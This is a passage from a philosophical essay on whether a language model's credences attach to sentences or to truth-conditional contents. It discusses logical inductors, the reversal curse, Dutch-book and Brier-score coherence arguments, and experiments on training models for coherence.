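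One trader in the paper deals only in a sentence $\phi$ and its double negation, "it is not the case that not-$\phi$". Suppose the prices are 40 cents and 60 cents. The trader buys as many shares of the cheaper sentence as the difference in dollars, here 0.2, and sells the same number of the dearer one. The two kinds of share must turn out to be worth the same, so the trader makes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 dollars whatever the truth is. In general, if the gap on day $n$ is $\delta_n$, the total profit after $N$ days is

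$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta_n^2$$

A logical inductor can't let this sum grow without limit. The gap can be 20 cents on many days but not on infinitely many, and it must shrink towards zero. When an equivalence takes a long proof, a similar trader is guaranteed its profit only once the proof has been found. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price eventually settles and that the final prices obey the axioms of probability, so equivalent sentences end up with equal credences.

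A logical inductor can also learn without waiting for each proof. If a quick procedure generates an endless list of theorems, the inductor eventually prices the $n$th theorem close to one dollar by day $n$, even when its proof will not arrive until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. But there is no useful bound on how long the learning takes, so a logical inductor can still have a large gap on any particular day.

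This picture is attractive for sententialism because the early credences really are credences in sentences, yet the reasoner is not simply irrational. But a trained language model has fixed weights, so it will have the same output probabilities for the same prompt tomorrow as it does today. Something else has to serve as the limit. Further training can't, because it produces a different network, and the present model's credences don't become reasonable because a successor has closed a gap.

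The best candidate is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Writing more lets a model compute more with the same weights, and it can write down that two sentences are equivalent and then use that fact. The limit would be the credence the model approaches as its reasoning gets longer, and a sententialist would predict that the gaps between its credences in equivalent sentences shrink along the way. No theorem guarantees this for a neural network, and its reasoning has a maximum length. If a gap remained however long the model reasoned, it would be hard to explain by saying that the model hadn't noticed the equivalence yet.

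### Human judgements of descriptions

People also give different probabilities to descriptions they could easily see are equivalent. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) report in *Support Theory* that one group of participants gave, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other participants gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

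In Tversky and Koehler's theory, each description $A$ of an event has some amount of support $s(A)$, which reflects the evidence that the description brings to mind. The judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is then

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of cases they would have overlooked. If "natural causes" has support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has 4, the probability of natural causes is 0.60. If "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" has support of 8, the probability rises to 8/12, or about 0.67. Judging the parts one at a time usually raises the total further.

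The formula has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, with assent and dissent in place of the two supports. This suggests that their definition can be read without reference to propositions. The probability of assent would then measure how much the network supports a particular sentence, and the formula would allow the passive sentence less support than the active one.

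Support theory covers some of the cases that Garber's model leaves out, since nobody needs a proof to see that cancer is a natural cause. It also predicts that spelling out the parts of a claim will raise its probability. It is less useful for explaining the questions about Fincher, because adding "Is it true that" does not spell out any part of the claim. The theory describes how people arrive at a judgement when asked, and they may have no standing credence in either description beforehand.

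### Facts learned in one order

If a model's credences attach to sentences, then teaching it a fact in one form might leave it ignorant of the same fact in another. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a case of this. They invented celebrities and facts about them, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on sentences stating those facts. The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The training data also included a further set of facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be reversed.

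They then tested the model on questions and sentence openings that it had not seen in training.

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When GPT-3 models trained on names followed by descriptions were given a description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the data. This held in all twelve runs across four model sizes.

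Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's mother or father 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text.

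Some swaps of this kind change the meaning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" need not follow from "A is B", so a fair test must invert the relation properly. The invented facts meet this requirement, because each description is meant to fit only one person.

The results fit sententialism less well than they first seem to. After fine-tuning on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could answer "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" and other prompts whose exact wording was new to it. What it had learned therefore covered many sentences, but only those that began with the description, so it was still narrower than the fact itself.

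Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training on "A is B" rewards the network for predicting B after A, so it attaches information about B to its representation of A. That step does not reward it for attaching information about A to its representation of B, even if that would be useful later. If they are right, the failure comes from training from left to right. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The model did not show the reversal curse at any scale of data tested, and it answered reversed questions about 4% better on average than forward ones.

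*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that changing the training data is enough to break the reversal curse in models trained left to right, even in a network with a single layer.

These remedies do not necessarily give a model one record of the fact instead of two. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with two methods that make a model fill in masked words. On the fictional celebrities, the masking methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% and 45.0%. But accuracy fell back to 0% when training never masked the entity that the reversed question asks for, so the models had learned the reverse direction only by practising something like it.

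Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and linear classifiers found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. The researchers conclude that the network probably stores two entries. A sententialist can cite this as evidence that one fact corresponds to two items inside the network. However, a more complicated, nonlinear link between the entries remains possible, and the language models were small.

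### Recent models and facts in the prompt

Newer models show a much smaller gap between direct and reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) covers 13 models. According to Google Research's summary of the study, each model gave eight answers per fact and task, both with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. The difference narrowed when the models reasoned in writing first, as it should if longer reasoning stands in for the limit.

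Reversed questions were no longer harder when the models could choose from a list of answers. They were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* treats this as evidence that the models know the fact in both directions but can't always recall it. If so, the failure would be one of recall, and a person who can't recall a name but recognises it at once does not have a lower credence in the fact.

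A list of answers also makes a reversed question easier, even if the model has only an entry that runs from name to description. Once "Uriah Hawthorne" is among the options, the model can start from the name and retrieve what it learned about him. The multiple-choice result therefore doesn't show whether the model's entry is two-way or one-way.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) tested the model without this help, by comparing the probabilities of four names that were not shown in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the celebrity data, Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost never right, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. It always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question.

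The same kind of model does far better when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt and got nearly perfect reversals. Berglund and colleagues had earlier given GPT-3 one fact at a time, with a few worked examples, and found 97% to 100% accuracy even for the smallest version. So a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can usually answer as if it had read "B is A". If the model has a credence in the fact at that moment, the credence doesn't seem to depend on word order. The strongest evidence for sentence-bound belief concerns how a network stores what it learned in training, but much of a chatbot's work uses information that a user has just supplied.

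Models can also learn to reverse some facts through training when the training data includes related facts. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of invented categories modelled on real ones, so that a statement like "birds include eagles" came with others like "eagles have wings". After fine-tuning on this set, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because the other statements gave it another way to reach the answer. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better. It even had a slight advantage for rephrased statements that kept the original order, so some of what the model learned in training did depend on wording.

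### Which sentences?

Sententialism has so far relied on an everyday idea of a sentence, but several things in or around a language model could count as a sentence.

If a sentence is a string of characters, then "A bat is stuck in the window" is a single object of credence, whether the conversation is about animals or cricket. An extra space between two words also makes a new string, and so potentially a new belief. Neither result is attractive. The network also never receives characters, because software first divides the text into tokens.

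A sentence might instead be a sequence of tokens. The trouble here is that the same string can often be divided in more than one way. Suppose a vocabulary contains "Fincher" and also "Fin" and "cher". After some prompt, the network gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.90, and it gives "Fin" 0.02 and then "cher" 0.5. The reply "Fincher" then has a probability of 0.90 by one route and 0.01 by the other. To get the probability of a string $x$, one has to add up all the token sequences $t$ that spell it:

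$$P(x) = \sum_{t \text{ spells } x} P(t)$$

As with synonyms of "Yes", this works for replies but not for questions. Chatbot software normally divides a question into tokens by a fixed rule, but a researcher can feed in the same question divided differently, and the probability of "Yes" may change. A sententialist who says that credences attach to token sequences would have to accept that a model can have two credences in what looks like one sentence on the screen. Two models with different vocabularies could also rarely disagree, since they would rarely have credences in the same token sequence.

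Philosophers would more naturally attach credences to sentences in a context. The context settles which kind of bat is meant, and who "he" is in "He directed Fight Club". But it is hard to say where the context ends. If an extra space or an irrelevant remark before the question changes the number, then the number depends on the whole prompt, not just on the sentence and the facts that fix its meaning.

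If the whole prompt is the object of credence, the model can never have two credences in one thing, because each prompt gets exactly one output distribution. No experiment could then count against the view, which only describes the function the network computes in the language of belief. An object of credence also has to be something that can be true or false, and a prompt containing instructions, a question and half a conversation is not.

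The remaining option is that the network translates its input into an inner code, something like sentences of its own, and the credences attach to those. If two English wordings share a translation, the model should treat them alike. This would explain why a small change in spacing need not matter to belief. But researchers would need some way to identify the inner sentences other than by the numbers the model outputs. Otherwise they could always explain a difference between two prompts by positing two translations.

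Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard networks on facts in which each person and relation had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The networks learned to reverse facts about people that they had seen in only one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. The reversal curse, which is the failure to make such reversals, arises when networks have to work with names.

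Wang and Sun suspect that a network forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it is about to produce the name, and doesn't connect the two. They also think that learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about others with similar names.

An inner language would need words that stay the same from one sentence to another. If the word for Uriah Hawthorne at the start of a thought is unrelated to the word for him at the end, then "Hawthorne composed it" and "its composer was Hawthorne" lack the shared vocabulary needed to infer one from the other. The networks that had such stable words did not show the reversal curse. The curse may therefore be a sign that models lack a well-organised inner language for believed sentences to be in, although it looked like evidence that they believe sentences.

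### What the view must predict

To be more than a new description of the outputs, sententialism has to say in advance what would count against it. One such prediction is that a sentence keeps roughly the same credence when the text around it changes in ways that don't matter to its truth. Let $x_{ij}$ be the number obtained for sentence $i$ in context $j$, and split it into parts:

$$x_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

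Here $m$ is the average, $a_i$ is the effect of the sentence, $b_j$ is the effect of the context on all sentences alike, and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of the particular combination of sentence and context. Suppose the active sentence about Fincher gets 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69 in three irrelevant contexts and the passive one gets 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49. Then the sentence accounts for nearly all of the variation, which gives some support to the idea that the model has a credence in each sentence. If the active sentence instead gets 0.70, 0.45 and 0.62 and the passive one gets 0.50, 0.66 and 0.58, most of the variation comes from $e_{ij}$, and the model has no stable credence in either sentence.

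Stability would not be enough, because a wording could raise or lower the probability of an answer by a constant amount for reasons unrelated to belief. A question that invites agreement, for example, might raise the probability of "Yes" in every context. A credence should also have systematic links to other credences. Someone who becomes surer that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should become surer that he has directed a film, and should rely on the claim when it is relevant to another question.

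In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied looser links. They began with 995 questions that the model Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, including one about which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. Measured by how often it repeated an answer, the model's confidence was 100%. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

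This does not yet show that the beliefs were unstable in the sense that matters here. What other people say is evidence, and a reasonable believer sometimes gives way to it. But the same perfect score evidently covered facts that the model held on to and facts that it gave up easily, so Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that could tell them apart. For 2,000 facts, they wrote an average of about eight further questions each on related matters, such as the career of the person who is the correct answer. The score for a fact is

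$$S = p^* \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

where $p^*$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the same for the $m$ related questions. A model that always gets the main question right, and gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, scores about 0.77.

They then compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had answered perfectly at first. When other speakers pressured the model, its accuracy fell less on facts whose neighbours it also knew.

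| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| OLMo2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |

The pattern held for all four models, and we would expect it if some answers belong to a network of connected beliefs and others are isolated phrases. It does not prove that the models make inferences, because few of the related questions follow logically from the main one. A model could answer many questions about a mathematician correctly, even when given false suggestions about him, simply because he came up often in its training text.

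The links that Xu and colleagues found also connect questions that share a subject but are worded differently. Someone who thinks that credences attach to contents would predict this too. The links would support sententialism in particular only if they depended on wording, so that strengthening the active sentence about Fincher also strengthened its consequences but strengthened the passive sentence less.

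The reversal experiments come closest to showing that credences attach to sentences, since the fine-tuned models could use a fact when prompted with one of its terms but not when prompted with the other. Yet those models could also use the fact in wordings they had never seen. These results best fit credences that attach to whole families of sentences that present a fact in the same direction, which is already closer to the view that credences attach to contents.

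## The view that the model is incoherent about one content

Suppose a language model assigns 0.70 to "Fincher directed Fight Club" and 0.50 to "Fight Club was directed by Fincher". The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations, so they have the same content if content is coarse-grained. Someone who keeps this view of content, and who takes the model's numbers to be credences, will conclude that the model has two credences in one content and that at least one of them has to change. They will judge the model as they would a doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving an operation and a 50% chance of dying from it, which is a mistake whatever happens to the patient.

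Such a model breaks the rule that Filbry and colleagues call extensionality. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, calls it the law of one price, after the economic principle that identical goods should cost the same everywhere. Two arguments for the probability axioms also support the rule. A gambler can take money from a believer who breaks it, and the believer's credences are less accurate than they could be.

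### A guaranteed loss

The kind of bet that would exploit Gemini's 3% and 10% also works against credences of 0.70 and 0.50. A gambler can use the active sentence to sell the model a bet that pays 50 cents if Fincher directed the film, for 35 cents, then use the passive sentence to buy it back for 25 cents. The gambler keeps 10 cents whether or not Fincher directed the film.

Andrews and Sarkar give a general formula for the largest profit that a gambler can guarantee. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives in reply to question $i$. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the right answer to question $i$ is "yes" in situation $j$, and 0 if it is "no". The gambler stakes $b_i$ on question $i$, with a negative number for a bet against. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is

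$$\ell(p) = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \leq 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the gambler's total profit in situation $j$. The minimum selects the gambler's worst situation, and the maximum selects the set of bets with the highest profit in its worst situation. For the two sentences about Fincher, the best stakes are −0.5 on the active one and 0.5 on the passive one. The profit is −0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 if it is false.

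The same number measures how far the model's answers are from being coherent:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i \; |p_i - q_i|$$

In the example, two credences are coherent if they are equal. The coherent pair nearest to (0.70, 0.50) is (0.60, 0.60), which is a change of 0.10 in each credence. For Gemini's 3% and 10%, the nearest coherent pair is 6.5% and 6.5%, so the profit is 0.035 per unit staked.

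The formula also covers sentences that are related but not equivalent. In one set of stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, the probability was 0.4000 for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 for a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 for either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who stakes a third of a unit on each of the separate events and a third against the combined one makes a third of the difference, about 0.011. Asking more questions can never lower the profit, so two models' scores are comparable only if both have answered the same questions. A score of zero does not show good judgement either. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

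A chatbot seldom bets, so the loss matters mainly because it shows that the model puts two prices on the same thing. But a gambler could make the same profit from two bookmakers who have never met and are each perfectly coherent. The argument therefore establishes a model's incoherence only if both credences belong to a single believer. Andrews and Sarkar add the more basic caution that the profit comes from a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs at all.

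### A guaranteed loss of accuracy

The argument from accuracy relies on how far credences are from the truth, not on betting. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better.

| Credences | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
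| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

A model that moved from the upper row to the lower one would become more accurate without learning anything about the film. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. For any credences that violate the probability axioms, there are others that satisfy the axioms and score better in every possible situation.

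The gain can be calculated in advance. Dragonevskiy shows that moving to the nearest coherent credences, measured in a straight line, improves the Brier score by at least the square of the distance moved, whatever the truth is. If the credences in two equivalent sentences differ by $d$, each moves by $d/2$, and the gain is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

A gap of 0.20 therefore reduces accuracy by 0.02. The gap between 0.92 and 0.85, in the earlier example of two questions about Fincher, reduces it by only about 0.002. The gambler's profit is proportional to the gap, but the loss of accuracy is proportional to the square of the gap, so someone who cares only about accuracy can ignore most small effects of wording.

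A better Brier score also doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model has credences of 0.70 and 0.20 in two wordings of a true claim. Averaging them to 0.45 improves the total score from 0.73 to about 0.61, but it puts both credences below one half, so the model goes from judging one wording correctly to judging neither correctly. Dragonevskiy made a small Qwen model's probabilities coherent after the fact. Reconciling its answers about claims and their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling its answers about the same claim in two question formats lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%.

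### If the two sentences could differ in truth value

A sententialist can respond to both calculations with Hacking's point about situations that a reasoner can't rule out. Someone who doesn't know that the two sentences are equivalent has to allow for a situation in which only the active one is true, as well as those in which both are true or both are false. In that situation, the gambler would pay out 50 cents on the active sentence and collect nothing on the passive one, for a net loss of 40 cents. The accuracy comparison would also reverse, since credences of 0.70 and 0.50 would score 0.34, while 0.60 in both sentences would score 0.52.

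The credences are coherent if the third situation counts as possible. A reasoner could assign probability 0.50 to both sentences being true, 0.30 to both being false, and 0.20 to only the active one being true. The active sentence then gets 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 and the passive one gets 0.50. Neither argument shows that this reasoner is incoherent.

As with Garber's model, the defence is much weaker for a plain paraphrase than for an equivalence that takes a long proof. In this case, the defence requires the model to assign a 20% probability to Fincher having directed a film that was not directed by Fincher. That defence is not available for a chatbot that can turn active sentences into passive ones on request and explain why the meaning stays the same.

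Limited computing power isn't much of an excuse either. Checking that a whole system of credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. We therefore shouldn't expect any reasoner, human or artificial, to be coherent about everything. But Dragonevskiy points out that checking groups of sentences of a small, fixed size, such as pairs of paraphrases, takes far less work, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of sentences.

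Even this easy check requires someone to put the two sentences side by side. A model answering a question in a new chat is given only one wording, and it will answer the other the same way only if the network processes both in much the same way. This helps explain how a model's confidence can differ between two sentences it would recognise as paraphrases, but it doesn't give the model a reason for the difference.

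### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish systems that break the norms of rationality from systems to which the norms don't apply. Their example of the second kind is a toaster, which has no consistent set of beliefs but which nobody calls irrational. They put purely pretrained models in the same group. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that removed the contradictions would match its training text less well. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

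On their account, it would make no difference if the network had built an internal picture of the world to predict the text. The picture would be good or bad only by how well it helped with prediction, and a simple but false one might help more. But if rewards for truthful answers have made a model aim at truth, then by the accuracy argument it has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that people have selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

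Dragonevskiy gives the claim about pretraining an exact form. He imagines a training text by two authors who contribute equally. Each is consistent, but one affirms a certain claim and the other denies it, and they differ in style. Suppose the author who affirms that Fincher directed the film uses the active voice 60% of the time, while the one who denies it uses the passive 60% of the time. Then 60% of active statements on the subject affirm the claim, but only 40% of passive ones do. A network that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 in the active voice and 0.40 in the passive. In general, if the more typical style of each author has a share of $(1+\rho)/2$, the two probabilities are

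$$\frac{1+\rho}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

and the gap between them is $\rho$. Here $\rho$ is 0.20, so a gambler can guarantee 0.10 per unit staked, as with 0.70 and 0.50. More text or a larger network would not help, since the predictions are already perfect.

In the training text, as Dragonevskiy agrees, the voice of a sentence is evidence about who wrote it, so one might object that the network has made no mistake. But someone using the finished model chooses the wording freely, and that choice carries no information about the film. Probabilities that are right for continuing the text are therefore wrong for answering the user. This supports Hofweber and colleagues on pretrained models, which can predict worse if their probabilities agree between wordings.

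Their claim about models tuned for truthfulness is harder to assess. As they admit, human raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true. Training for truth may also do nothing to make a model's answers agree with one another. In experiments that bear on this, Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions with known answers, and in some runs added a penalty equal to the profit a gambler could guarantee. He compared the same claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

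| Training | Correct on new facts | Guaranteed profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 0.097 |
| Correct answers | 83.2% | 0.116 |
| Correct answers, Brier score and gambler's profit | 84.8% | 0.041 |

Training on correct answers made the model much more accurate but did not bring its answers in the two formats closer together. In further runs, Dragonevskiy added the Brier score to the training but not the gambler's profit, and the gambler's guaranteed profit stayed high, at 0.137. The gap closed only when the training penalised it directly. These results come from a single small model, and the two formats differ in language as well as in wording, so larger models or plainer paraphrases might behave differently.

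Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this, since they argue only that truth-tuned models ought to be coherent, not that they will be. But they base that norm on what training selects for, and here training selected for the correctness of each answer separately. Their best reply is that a fully accurate model would also be coherent across wordings, because its credence in every wording of a true claim would be close to 1. The accuracy argument then applies to any remaining error.

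A model can also easily be coherent without being accurate. When Dragonevskiy penalised the gambler's profit without adding the Brier score, half of the runs produced poor models. Some gave a probability of 0.5 to everything, which no gambler can exploit, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Untrained models can look coherent for a similar reason. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen was close to coherent within a single format, but it was almost completely certain of nearly every answer, true or false.

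### Training text from people who disagree

If a truth-tuned model is incoherent, we cannot immediately tell whether it has failed to follow a norm of rationality or has faithfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to testing how rational a model is, because the model has been trained both to predict text and to tell the truth.

Early measurements did not separate the two. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhu and Griffiths, who found that language models' probability judgements broke identities that hold for every probability function. The violations resembled those in human judgements, possibly because the models had picked them up from human text. The finding doesn't hold for every newer model. *Beyond Calibration* reports that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to almost exactly 1.

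Li and colleagues show that some of the incoherence depends on how researchers obtain the numbers. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked of each label both whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When the probabilities were taken from the first token of the reply, Qwen3.8-27B missed this total by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs it leaned towards "no" on both questions. When the same model stated its probabilities, it missed by 0.122. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064. Qwen's weights were the same under both methods, so the contradictory text it learned from can't fully explain the larger figure.

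In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 networks from scratch on an artificial language so that they could control the training text. The language has names for 200 objects and two relations, R and S, which work like "is less than" and "is greater than", so "aRb" is equivalent to "bSa". For each network, 15 simulated authors wrote 100,000 texts. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the objects, but the authors disagreed. To obtain a credence in "aRb", Betz and Richardson hid the middle letter and recorded the probability the network gave to R.

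The networks' credences in a statement and its negation added up to 1, but this shows little about their coherence, because R and S are alternatives for filling the same gap. A credence conditional on several statements often depended on the order of the statements, which violates the probability axioms. Some networks also failed more than 15% of the transitivity tests, which required the credence in "aRc" to be at least the product of the credences in "aRb" and "bRc".

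Betz and Richardson suggest that the networks in effect combine the authors' opinions one sentence at a time. Majority votes on separate sentences can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three objects, from lowest to highest, as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two of the three place a below b, two place b below c, and two place c below a, so the majority opinions cannot all be true.

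A network that gave each sentence the share of authors who agree with it would have credences of 2/3 in "aRb", 2/3 in "bRc" and 1/3 in "aRc". It would fail the transitivity test, since 1/3 is less than 4/9. But these credences are coherent, because they result from giving each author's ranking a probability of 1/3. Betz and Richardson say that their transitivity test goes beyond the laws of probability. Order effects are better evidence of incoherence in the strict sense.

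They then had the networks generate texts from statements in which the networks had high credences, and trained them further on these texts and some of the original ones. Order effects weakened, and fewer transitivity tests failed. Most of the other measures improved too, although some that were already good or unusually hard did not. Since the networks had received no new outside information, some of their incoherence had evidently come from not drawing the consequences of what they already believed. This fits the incoherence view well, because it suggests that a system can correct such mistakes by working through its own beliefs.

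The researchers later taught the networks a new fact that conflicted with the authors' shared beliefs. Networks that kept training on their own texts stayed about as coherent as before. In one version without such texts, the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled and the networks' credences became almost completely uninformative.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues controlled the coherence of the training text more directly in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024). As Hofweber and colleagues summarise the result, the more incoherent the text, the more incoherent the probabilities of a model trained on it from scratch. They count this in favour of the view that norms of rationality are effective in models. That reading is doubtful, because a model that simply copies the statistics of its text would also become more coherent as the text did, and by their own argument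 a purely pretrained model is under no norm to be coherent. The experiment does show that the data are an important source of incoherence, but it does not settle whether tuning for truthfulness can overcome what a model learned from contradictory text.

### Incoherence from choosing an answer

Better data might not be enough to make a model coherent if Goldstein is right in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities respect meaning, and so reflect a single coherent view of the claims, but argues that its answers would still be incoherent.

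Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model is undecided between three hypotheses about their chances:

| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row obeys the probability axioms. Suppose the model gives each possible answer the total probability of the hypotheses that imply it, and always outputs the most probable answer. It will then answer 30% for A and 40% for B. But for "A or B" the answer "30%" has a total probability of 0.6, so the model will answer 30% again, although coherence with its answers for A and B requires 70%.

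If each bet pays 100 dollars, a model that trades at these prices will buy a bet on A for 30 dollars and a bet on B for 40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses 40 dollars. A person undecided between the same hypotheses would average over them, weighting each by its probability. This gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

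The argument does not explain why paraphrases should get different answers. If token probabilities respect meaning, two equivalent questions have the same most probable answer, so a model that always gives the most probable answer will answer both alike. The 0.70 and 0.50 for the sentences about Fincher violate Goldstein's assumption rather than follow from it. If the model picks its answers at random, it can answer two wordings differently, but it can also give different answers to the same wording asked twice. Chance may therefore account for part of the gap between Gemini's stated 3% and 10%.

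A model could escape the argument by averaging the hypotheses first and then putting nearly all its probability on the answer "21%". Goldstein grants that such a model may be conceivable, but replies that it goes against the design of language models, because predicting varied text rewards a spread of probabilities and training penalises extreme ones. His reply is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. As Wagner and Abend explain, training by reward pushes probability towards the best reply. If the task is to estimate a chance, the best reply is the average. A model that reasons in writing can also work out the average before it answers. GPT-5's nearly perfect results on negation show that high coherence is possible in at least one simple case, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice than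 earlier ones.

Alternatively, a model may have coherent credences somewhere inside the network but lose that coherence on the way to its output. Goldstein answers that such internal states would not be beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce sensible action, while these states would produce bets that are certain to lose money. This is a demanding standard for belief, since people also make bad bets, and Goldstein accepts that incoherent preferences don't rule out beliefs in people. He thinks the cases differ because we can explain human lapses as noise or as particular biases that disturb a general tendency to choose well, whereas a model's token probabilities already explain everything it outputs. But neurons can also fully explain a person's behaviour, and that explanation doesn't compete with one in terms of beliefs.

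Goldstein is more sympathetic to the reply that a model can be coherent within one conversation. If it has already answered 30% for A and 40% for B, and can see those answers, it can work out that "A or B" must get 70%. He suggests that the believer might then be something that exists only for the length of a conversation, instead of the underlying model. If so, credences of 0.70 and 0.50 from separate chats would belong to two believers who disagree, as two bookmakers might, and neither would be incoherent. But bookmakers usually disagree because they know different things. These two believers have the same weights and have read the same text except for the voice of a verb. It would be strange to excuse their disagreement when neither has any reason for it.

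## Contents finer than truth conditions and coarser than sentences

Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair can be fairly sure that Orwell was a writer and doubt that Blair was. On the usual philosophical account of names, the two claims are true in exactly the same possible situations, but few people would call this person irrational. But it would be irrational to be more confident that Orwell was a writer than that he was an author. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, wants a theory of credence to respect both judgements. Sententialism, which assigns credences to sentences, by itself permits both differences in confidence, while a theory that assigns them to sets of possible situations rules out both.

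A theory in between would say that the Orwell and Blair sentences express different beliefs, but that replacing "writer" with "author" changes only the wording. A language model could then reasonably assign different probabilities to the Orwell and Blair sentences, but not to sentences that differ only in using "writer" or "author".

### One person under two names

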